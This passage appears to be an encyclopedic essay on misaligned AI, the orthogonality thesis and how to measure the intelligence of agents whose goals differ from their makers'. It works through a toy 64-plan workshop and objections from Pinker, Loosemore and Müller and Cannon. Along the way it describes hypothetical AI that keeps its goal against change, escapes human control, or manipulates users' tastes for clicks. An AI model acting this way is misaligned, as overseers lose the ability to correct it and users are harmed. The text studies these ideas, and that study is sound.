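# Intelligent but misaligned AI, and how to measure the intelligence of such systems

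## What intelligence, goals and misalignment mean here

An artificial intelligence system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those of the people it should serve. It may still be very good at pursuing its own goals. Its intelligence is hard to measure because most intelligence tests count successes at a set task, on the assumption that the test-taker is trying to do the task.

Suppose an examiner wants staples and leaves a machine overnight with a coil of wire and a staple press. The machine is very good at making paperclips, and by morning it has made several thousand of them and no staples. If the examiner counts only staples, the machine scores the same as one that did nothing, even though making the paperclips took ability.

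### Knowing things and achieving goals

Part of the trouble is that "intelligence" has many definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some describe knowledge or understanding. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon wrote in 1921 of "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and the Random House dictionary describes an aptitude for grasping truths, facts and meanings. Others describe achieving goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines it as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain, and adds that some people want good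 grades while others want to play basketball well.

Half of the eighteen definitions of intelligence from AI researchers contain the word "goal" or "goals", but none of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies do.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) object to the knowledge sense with the example of a library. It holds a great deal of knowledge, but few people would call it intelligent. They conclude that knowledge counts only if something can use it effectively for a purpose, and they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They allow that something with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract way, but reply that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. This is a reason to measure intelligence in the goal sense, but it doesn't rule out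 the knowledge sense as a concept. A system that forecasts the weather perfectly and does nothing else knows a lot, whether or not we call it intelligent.

Other writers define intelligence slightly differently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which partly covers both senses. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) treats resemblance to human abilities such as attention, memory and reasoning as a separate criterion, but finds no agreement on which abilities to include. He writes that the goal sense lets an observer judge a system from its outward behaviour, without a theory of mind, but that "success" means something different for every task.

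The paperclip machine is a puzzle mainly when intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. An examiner could try to avoid the puzzle by giving the machine a written exam on metallurgy, but this would work only if the machine made an effort to answer.

### Agents, policies and what agents pursue

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies the word to humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats in *If We Succeed* (2022). In ordinary English an agent acts for somebody, as an estate agent does, and Molina notes that some AI researchers use the word that way too. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the technical term does not imply acting for anyone. This matters here because a misaligned agent is one that fails to act for the people who expected it to.

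A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks an action given what it has observed. Russell's example in *Human Compatible* (2019) is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling in place. When it senses rising glucose, it swims longer and tumbles less; when glucose falls, it does the reverse. This policy tends to bring the bacterium more glucose, which Russell says we may assume is what it wants. We have to assume this because a bacterium can't report its goal, so an observer must infer the goal from its behaviour. The same difficulty arises with much larger systems.

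Where an agent's preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can stand in for them. A utility function, written U, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if it had such a function and chose the actions with the highest expected utility. One condition is that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a policy π and outcomes o:

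EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

The function describes the agent from outside. Nothing requires a table of numbers to sit somewhere in the agent's head.

People often confuse reward with utility. Utility describes what the agent itself prefers, whereas reward is a number that the environment or the trainer sends the agent to indicate how well it is doing. A dog that has learned to sit for biscuits, for example, may still prefer to chase squirrels. Legg and Hutter introduce reward through animal testing. An experimenter cannot explain a goal to a rat, so the experimenter steers it with food, and Legg and Hutter propose to steer machines in the same way. They warn that the subject must then work out what the task is as well as perform it, and that the score combines the two.

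A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The paperclip machine protects its power supply only because it needs power to make clips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He illustrates it with deliberately odd goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

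The last term, description complexity, comes from computer science and is written K. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) uses the more common name, Kolmogorov complexity. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low K because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high K because no program can do much better than list them. Raven's progressive matrices, a widely used intelligence test, rely on the same idea without the mathematics. The candidate has to continue a sequence of shapes, and the right continuation is the one that follows from the simplest pattern. Goals and environments also have a description complexity, which a measure can use to give simple ones more weight than contrived ones.

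### Misaligned with whom

Russell recounts in *Human Compatible* that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire. Wiener drew this lesson after seeing a checkers program learn to play far better than Arthur Samuel, who wrote it.

Russell contrasts the usual definition of an intelligent machine, one whose actions we can expect to achieve its own objectives, with that of a beneficial machine, one whose actions we can expect to achieve ours. Both are matters of degree. The paperclip machine is very intelligent by this definition, but it does very little to benefit an examiner who wants staples.

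Russell also says it was a mistake to apply the first definition to machines as well as humans. He argues that humans are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, so the field should build machines that pursue our objectives and remain uncertain about what those are. This is persuasive as advice on what to build, but it would be a poor way to measure intelligence, because a machine that outwitted its makers while pursuing other objectives would count as unintelligent. Russell's own warning depends on separating a machine's competence from whether it pursues our objectives. *If We Succeed* describes a recipe for catastrophe that combines a "highly competent machine" with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, and "competent" there can only refer to the machine's own objectives.

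Definitions of misalignment also differ on whose goals count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, counts conflict with the goals of designers or users, or with ethical standards. The same system can therefore be misaligned under one definition but not the other. Russell gives the example of software that selects social media posts, which companies typically design to maximize clicks. He argues that such software can do better by changing people's tastes than by catering to them, because users with more extreme views click more predictably. If he is right, the software serves the company that earns money from the clicks but works against its users. Russell is inconsistent about the wider consequences.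 *Human Compatible* blames the software for a resurgence of fascism, while his shorter essay on the problem of control says the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. He adds that these algorithms are not particularly intelligent, so a system can be misaligned without being highly intelligent.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. This system is misaligned because it has an undesirable goal, but it is no cause for alarm. The example is part of a sceptical argument that anyone who concludes that misaligned AI will disempower humanity must mean something much stronger by "misaligned". The weaker sense is enough to matter when measuring intelligence, since even a small difference in goals can lower a system's score for reasons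 unrelated to its ability.

Misalignment differs from incompetence. A second machine might pursue staples but jam the press every time, so the examiner would find no staples from either it or the paperclip maker. The second machine has failed at its own goal, much as *E. coli* would in a variant that Russell describes, where every trail of glucose leads to a spot of poison and the bacterium keeps following the trails because it cannot learn. The paperclip maker has succeeded, but at a goal the examiner does not share. More skill would therefore help the second machine make staples, but would lead the paperclip maker to produce more paperclips. A system can also have both faults, pursuing the wrong goal and doing it badly.

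Psychologists have long known a version of this problem, since a bored child and a slow child can both hand in a blank test. In a definition collected by Legg and Hutter, the psychologist C. L. Burt says that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry". A fixed-objective test, which scores every system by one objective set beforehand, cannot rule out such effects when the system is pursuing a different objective.

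### A workshop with 64 plans

A very small world helps in comparing measures, because one can count everything in it. An agent stands in a workshop with 1 unit of energy and has three moves. Each move is one of four:

- charge, which doubles the energy;
- make clips, which turns all the energy into paperclips, one clip per unit;
- make staples, which does the same for staples;
- wait, which changes nothing.

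Nothing here happens by chance, so a policy amounts to a list of three moves. There are four options for each move, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible policies.

The agent's output depends only on the first move in which it makes something, because that move uses all its energy and charging only doubles the energy it has, so it can't recharge from zero. To count the plans that yield clips, we therefore only need to consider when the agent first makes something, how much energy it has by then, and whether it chooses clips.

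If it makes clips on the first move, it gets 1 clip whatever it does next (16 plans). If it first makes clips on the second move, it gets 2 clips if it charged before that (4 plans) and 1 if it waited (4 plans). If it first makes clips on the third move, it gets 4 after two charges (1 plan), 2 after one charge and one wait in either order (2 plans), and 1 after two waits (1 plan). In total, 1 plan yields 4 clips, 6 yield exactly 2, and 21 yield exactly 1.

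| Clips | Number of plans, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| at least 2 | 7 |
| at least 1 | 28 |
| none | 36 |

The same counts hold for staples, since the moves that make clips and staples are mirror images. No plan yields both products. Of the 36 plans that yield no clips, 28 yield staples and the other 8 consist entirely of charging and waiting.

Four agents work in this world, each with one plan.

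| Agent | Plan | Clips | Staples | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | charge, charge, make clips | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Staple-maker | charge, charge, make staples | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hoarder | charge, charge, charge | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Blunderer | wait, make staples, make clips | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The blunderer wastes its first move, spends its single unit of energy on one staple, and then tries to make clips with no energy left. It had a better plan available whether it wanted as many clips as possible or as many staples as possible. The hoarder's goal is harder to infer, because its plan would look the same whether it valued energy for its own sake or was saving for a fourth move that never came. Whether the clip-maker or the staple-maker is the misaligned one depends on whether the workshop's owner wanted clips or staples.

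## The argument that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The clip-maker and the staple-maker in the workshop are equally skilled but want different things. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so even a very intelligent machine could keep making paperclips. Many people doubt this because they expect such a machine to see that paperclips are pointless and take up something better.

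Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If one axis stands for intelligence and the other for goals, nearly every point on the graph corresponds to an agent that could exist. "More or less" allows for exceptions, some of which Bostrom names himself, while "in principle" and "possible" limit the claim to what could exist, regardless of what people end up building.

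Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a fully rational agent must also have sensible preferences. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis is only about intelligence, and the man could still be very good at planning so that all his agony falls on Tuesdays.

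Bostrom thinks people find the thesis odd because they know only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

### Hume on reason and desire

The idea is older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", by which he means desires. In his view, we use reason to learn what causes what, but desire moves us to act. One of his examples is a merchant who adds up his accounts with another person to find what sum would pay his debt. The merchant does the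 arithmetic only because he already has a use for the answer.

Hume argues that a desire can be unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that tastes bad, or the person may choose means that cannot achieve it. In both cases Hume blames the judgment and not the desire. He concludes that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger isn't contrary to reason. By this standard, the blunderer in the workshop reasons badly if it wants as much as possible of either product, but the clip-maker's preference for clips over staples isn't contrary to reason.

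The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports "heated debate" about how far Hume meant this. Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, notes that many scholars have tried to show that he did have an account of rational ends. Their evidence includes his remarks on calm passions such as benevolence, which people easily mistake for reason.

Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume were mistaken and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, could move a person to act without any desire. A very intelligent agent might still have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might never acquire them, or its makeup might be so alien that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

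### A planner with a replaceable goal

Hume's division between reason and desire can also serve as a design for a machine. A simple planner works in four steps:

1. It takes a utility function U as an input.
2. For each policy π, it predicts the possible outcomes o and their probabilities, P(o | π).
3. It computes each policy's expected utility, EU(π), from those probabilities and U.
4. It carries out the policy with the highest expected utility.

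The predictions in step 2 depend on how the world works, not on U, and step 4 only compares numbers. If someone replaces U with another function, the planner will still predict as accurately and search as thoroughly, and it will pursue the new goal with the same skill.

A planner for the workshop can go through all 64 plans, work out how many clips and staples and how much energy each would leave, and pick the plan with the highest score. If U counts clips, it charges twice and then makes clips. If U counts staples, it makes staples in the last step instead, and if U counts the energy left, it charges three times. The clip-maker, the staple-maker and the hoarder could therefore be the same program with one line changed. The planner searches just as well when no plan in this workshop can achieve the goal. For example, if U gives 1 for exactly three clips and 0 for anything else, all 64 plans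 score 0, because none yields three clips.

In a larger world no planner can predict everything, so it must choose what to think about, and its goal will affect that choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a machine that cares only about paperclips would still learn physics if it were intelligent enough. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, he reasons that if we can see that knowledge of electromagnetism would help to make more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker can see it too. It would study physics in order to make paperclips, without any curiosity about physics for its own sake.

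Yudkowsky also makes the argument with people instead of a program. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a policy would produce, or looking for a policy that produces more. We would also still remember to eat. Minds that don't care about paperclips can therefore do all the thinking needed to make them well.

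He and Nate Soares extend this argument in *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that for every mind that could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes if paid enough, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control its actions. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family doesn't stop because cubes are boring, and neither would the second mind. They add that this mind could do very well in a written exam on ethics without acting on any of its answers. An examiner who has only written answers therefore can't assume that the mind would act on them.

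A machine that can rewrite itself would still have reason to keep its goal. Yudkowsky argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and he doesn't want them. Similarly, a planner that counts paperclips would predict fewer paperclips if it changed its goal. But this is at most a strong tendency. Bostrom lists circumstances in which an agent would have reason to change its final goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others who can inspect its goals will make deals with it.

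### Armstrong's narrower thesis

The planner has a separate place for its goal, but neural networks and human brains don't. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to extend the argument to agents of every design. He begins by conceding that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. His own version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

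This is narrower than Bostrom's thesis in several ways. Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" suggests that one could change an agent's intelligence without changing its goal, whereas Armstrong claims only that the agents could exist. He ignores lower levels of intelligence, because anyone can make an intelligent agent less intelligent. He thinks his arguments make even this narrower thesis more likely, but do not prove it, for agents that people could build. For those agents, he therefore makes only the weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

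He also needs a way to tell whether an agent has a goal. His informal test is whether the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The workshop has only one starting position, so it is too small for this test.

Armstrong starts with idealized agents. AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by Marcus Hutter, maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, and no other agent can outperform it by more than a finite constant. No computer could run AIXI, but it would pursue any measurable goal if it were rewarded for achieving that goal. The restriction to measurable goals matters because, as Yudkowsky notes on Arbital, a computable variant called AIXI-tl can only have goals about what reaches its senses. It would be hard to adapt it to have goals about whether there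 are actually diamonds in the world.

To move from ideal agents to physically possible ones, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G designing the best real machine for achieving G. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent machine with goal G can exist, even though its designer can't. The argument depends on that success, and the best possible machine for G might still be a poor one. Armstrong therefore argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, no training, evolution or engineering could ever produce an efficient machine that pursues it, and that even a rich human society highly motivated to achieve G would fail.

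The human society is his most persuasive example, because people do pursue strange goals competently when someone pays or threatens them. But they do it for the money or to avoid harm. The example is good evidence that an agent can be skilled at achieving a goal G without caring about G, but it doesn't include an agent that wants G for its own sake.

Armstrong tries to close this gap by considering human-level AI, which can do any task at least as well as an average person. If people can build such an AI, he thinks they could give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People do an even wider range of things as a means to their goals. For example, a person held at gunpoint may work hard at whatever the gunman demands, without becoming any more or less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining the roles of gunman and victim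 in one program. One part checks progress towards a goal G and punishes or erases the other if progress is insufficient. The other part is a human-level mind whose main goal is to survive, so it works hard at G.

From the outside, this program looks like a competent agent with goal G, but the part that does the thinking aims only to survive. G is therefore a final goal only if the whole program counts as the agent. Armstrong expects that a human-like mind in this position would soon adopt G as its own. He also describes other agents that would widen the range of goals, such as one that exists only to frustrate another agent's plans.

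He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, which would outdo the best humans at almost everything, because the process that produces such a machine might lead to only some of the possible goals. One opposing view, which he calls convergence, is that every human-designed superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. He finds this very unlikely, because designers who wanted an AI to pursue a goal G would do their best to keep it from drifting to another goal, and so would an AI improving itself to achieve G. He also asks why failed attempts to instil G should all lead to the same few goals rather than scatter widely. He admits that his argument is weaker against the more modest view that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

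Armstrong's argument from oracles applies to both views. An oracle here is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If somebody connected one to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that oracles are possible. In the workshop, an oracle could be a printed list of the 64 plans and their results, which would be equally useful to someone who wanted clips and someone who wanted staples. With billions of plans, the combined system would do well only if the human-level AI thought to ask about the good ones, and Armstrong doesn't address that limit.

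A reader of *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of the paper, proposed the simpler claim that if an agent with goal G is possible, then so is a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G. This claim captures most of what Armstrong's arguments support and avoids the question of how many goals "more or less any" includes.

### Another system that does the opposite

Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on the site Read the Sequences. A mind is a physical system, and if one physical system does X after hearing an argument, there ought to be another that hears the same argument and does Y. Suppose that a transistor in some machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. We could build a very similar machine with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man inside, who climbs out at that moment and sets the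 output to −3 volts. An argument that convinced every possible mind would have to stop him, but nothing built into the machine could do that. So whether an argument is compelling, including an argument against making paperclips, depends on the mind that hears it.

He supports this by counting the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, of which there are about two to the power of a trillion. Each one is a possible counterexample to a claim about all such minds, and a possible example for a claim that at least one of them has some property.

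The large number of possible minds is not enough to prove the claim. A commenter on the Arbital page compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, when in fact none does. Yudkowsky considers the objection that the same reasoning implies that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may well be possible, but we would expect them to be weak or defective in other ways.

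One of the examples in Yudkowsky's essay has the same weakness. After drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, one mind puts the probability that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another, using the same rules of probability but a different starting assumption, puts it at 2/7. Both minds are possible, but if most of the balls are red, the second will lose its bets.

The best reply is that goals differ from beliefs in this respect. An agent that checks its beliefs against its observations will tend to drop the false ones, and if it doesn't, its plans will fail. But nothing the clip-maker observes could show that its desire for clips is false, and the desire doesn't make its predictions worse. The grey man is therefore a reason to think that minds with strange goals are possible, but we need the planner to show that they can also be highly capable.

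### The exceptions

Some combinations of goal and intelligence don't work. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, because such goals would need too much memory. Armstrong points out that even a clever agent could not function as an intelligent being if it took five planets' worth of material to describe its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was.

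In the workshop, "count the clips" is a very short program. An arbitrary ranking of the 64 plans is longer, at about 296 bits, because there are 64! possible orders. If the agent had thirty moves instead of three, there would be 2⁶⁰ plans, and an arbitrary ranking of them would fill more than eight billion gigabytes. Nearly all possible rankings are arbitrary, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. "More or less any final goal" therefore has to mean goals whose description complexity is low enough for the agent to store and use them, which excludes most of the goals that are mathematically possible. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* includes this restriction in its version of the thesis, that intelligence can in principle be directed toward "any compact goal".

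Other goals are self-defeating. Bostrom says an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such a mind could have become intelligent. He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's intelligence indirectly, such as a wish to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient.

The goal of ceasing to exist as quickly as possible is a similar case, but it doesn't refer to intelligence, so Armstrong's exclusions don't cover it. An agent with this goal could be highly intelligent when first switched on, and its intelligence might help it find the quickest way to stop existing. If the thesis is only about which agents can exist, this agent isn't a counterexample. But it would have hardly any time to learn, and an examiner would have almost nothing to measure.

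It is less clear whether the argument applies to impossible goals. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no agent could do for any payment. Armstrong accepts that an agent could have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. These views are compatible, because an agent can try to do something impossible. A test that counted its successes would give it a score of zero, however intelligent it was.

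### Possible, easy and likely

The arguments so far concern which agents are possible. Whether a capable agent with a strange goal would be about as easy to build as any other is a separate question, and so is whether people are likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI tend to confuse the possibility of unfriendly AI with its likelihood, or even with near-certainty. It partly blames misleading language in the papers that introduced the thesis, and calls "orthogonality" a poor choice of name.

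The complaint is fair about how people use the thesis, but Bostrom does make the distinction in a footnote. He writes that nearly any combination of final goal and intelligence is logically possible, but this doesn't mean it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even if we knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also claims only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

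If a highly capable agent with another goal could exist, then a low count of staples doesn't prove low ability, even if such agents are rare. An examiner also can't work out an agent's goals from its intelligence. Armstrong concludes that we have to figure out the goals directly.

How easy such agents would be to build depends partly on whether a strange goal makes an agent less efficient. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for every achievable goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent doesn't need to be complicated, inefficient or twisted in any way. The planner is evidence for the strong form, but only for agents of its own kind of design.

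Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was less sure about other designs in a discussion on Arbital. He thought 99% confidence was far too high even if the agent only had to be half as efficient as the best alternative, though he would still have called that version "very likely". He suggested that powerful agents might constantly have to spend effort to stop their internal processes from working for their own ends, and that agents with simple values might spend less. He thought human values were more likely than paperclips to have this problem, but he expected the disadvantage to be modest. In his rough model of two rival projects whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% disadvantage would still be more productive about 48% of the time.

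Advocates of the thesis differ on how easily people could give a machine the goal they have chosen. Bostrom writes early in his paper that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. In his conclusion he writes that it is "probably technically easier". This is plausible for a planner, where someone has to write the goal down. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of modern neural networks, which are trained by gradient descent, a method that adjusts the network's numbers in many small steps to improve its results. On If Anyone Builds It they claim that the only preferences this method makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones. They add that this point is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis, and they are right, because the argument from the planner starts with U already in place.

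How likely developers are to build such agents depends on what they try to do and how well their methods work. Armstrong expects them to aim for a narrow range of goals, but notes that they may fail to produce those goals, or may succeed and then realize the goals weren't what they wanted. *Instrumental Convergence*, also on If Anyone Builds It, separates the claim that current methods can produce an enormously wide variety of final goals from the claim about what is possible in principle. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that a system's goals may go somewhat astray in unfamiliar situations, but finds that no existing example comes close to what a catastrophe would require. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

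## Objections that intelligence itself shapes an agent's goals

Critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that a planner could be very intelligent if it can pursue any goal but never considers whether its goal is worth pursuing. Some base this doubt on what the word "intelligence" means, and others on how minds have to work.

### Whether a paperclip maximizer would count as intelligent

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses machines that carry out an order in a disastrous way nobody intended. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing one goal against others. On this view, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would be stupid. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly doubts that a machine could be smarter than any human and yet lack common sense.

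Richard Loosemore makes the objection more practical in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI told to make people happy, and it puts them on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine while they protest. Loosemore argues that a machine that could misread one instruction so badly would make equally bad mistakes about everything else, so it would never become clever enough to overpower anyone.

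Rob Bensinger of MIRI answers this kind of objection in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). A superintelligent machine would probably understand what its makers meant, but it would act on that understanding only if it already had the goal of doing what they meant. The staple-maker in the workshop could read a note from the owner asking for clips, understand it perfectly and go on making staples. It would still predict the results of all 64 plans correctly. Loosemore's argument requires a mistake that could spread to the rest of the machine's thinking, and the staple-maker hasn't made one.

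Bensinger's reply works best for a machine whose goal somebody wrote down in advance, separately from what the machine later learned. Nobody writes down the goal of a large language model. It learns from text, and the training that teaches it what people mean can also teach it to act accordingly. Language models often do what their users meant even when the request was poorly worded. A machine could know what we want without caring about it, but the reply doesn't show how often training will produce such a machine.

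An online essay, *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, develops the objection with a thought experiment in which every algorithm that can run on finite hardware controls a robot body in a simulation of Earth, and the one that makes the most paperclips on average wins. The winner would never question its goal, since doing so might lead it to switch goals and make fewer paperclips. The essay infers that it would also lack self-reflection, ethical understanding, a coherent view of the world and much of its creativity, which would make it more like a bundle of specialized tools than a general intelligence. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that an army of such robots would generally lose to an army with true general intelligence.

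The contest selects only for making paperclips. If creativity or a broad view of the world helps a machine do that, or helps it defeat an army that wants to stop it, the winning algorithm will have it. The winner may lack abilities that don't help, but this won't make it any worse at producing paperclips. One commenter also asks whether the problem with psychopaths is really that they aren't smart enough to know that other people dislike pain.

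We could reserve the word "intelligent" for machines with sensible goals, but we would then need another word for what the paperclip machine is good at, and the machine would be just as dangerous. An examiner using this narrower definition could correctly call the machine unintelligent without knowing what it can do.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of "intelligence"

A subtler objection accepts that a machine with a foolish goal could be intelligent in one sense of the word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to humanity needs a second sense as well. They reconstruct that case as two premises:

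1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, one that could end in human extinction.

In the first premise, they take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human cognitive abilities or more. Bostrom, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second premise, they take "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. They think both premises are true when read this way, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the word changes meaning between them. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the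 second premise would then hold only for that part.

Müller and Cannon next try using one sense of intelligence in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, they find the second premise doubtful. People who grew up with the goal of counting grains of sand could reflect on it and give it up, so a machine that far exceeds us in nearly every domain should be able to do this too. Someone might reply that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would never bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon answer that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

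If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first one is hard to defend. Existing chess programs play better than any human, but they process nothing beyond the board and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. They see no principled reason why a machine that can widen its frame this far could not also ask whether winning matters. In their example, the usual argument assumes that a greatly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo could conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking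 it. They find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He points out that a machine can consider a thought without accepting it as true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins to this machine, the claim is false when killing everyone wouldn't reduce its wins, and its intelligence would help it avoid believing it. Similarly, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

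Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, though he leaves open how often it would. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goal, because in AI a goal is whatever the system acts to achieve. But he expects it to revise its final goal rarely, if ever, outside special situations involving other agents. Like Gandhi when offered the pill, it would judge the change by the goal it already has. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a clever machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would have had a different goal from the start, which was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer comes close to making his claim true by definition, and he admits it is a little circular because it assumes that stable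 final goals are possible.

Müller and Cannon's own examples support Häggström better than his answer to Lindenfors does. Their general keeps changing frames and may even decide to lose a battle, but her goal throughout is to win the war. Their adult who lets a child win at chess already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. People have many goals and can judge one by another. A machine with a single final goal would have no other goal to judge it by, however far it widened its frame.

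People revise their goals, so general intelligence allows such revision. Müller and Cannon need the stronger claim that general intelligence requires it, or at least makes it very likely. They note that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of general intelligence, cannot revise its reward function. AIXI is therefore evidence that an agent can be extremely capable without reflecting on its goals, but not that an agent that does reflect on its goals would keep them.

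Müller and Cannon are right that the argument is invalid if its premises use different senses of "intelligence", but it is easy to repair. The second premise can say that a system capable enough to escape human control could still have a final goal whose pursuit would be disastrous for us. The argument then uses one sense of intelligence throughout, and the premise doesn't need to cover every possible goal. To refute this version, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably removes disastrous goals. They themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

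### Moral facts and the motivation to act on them

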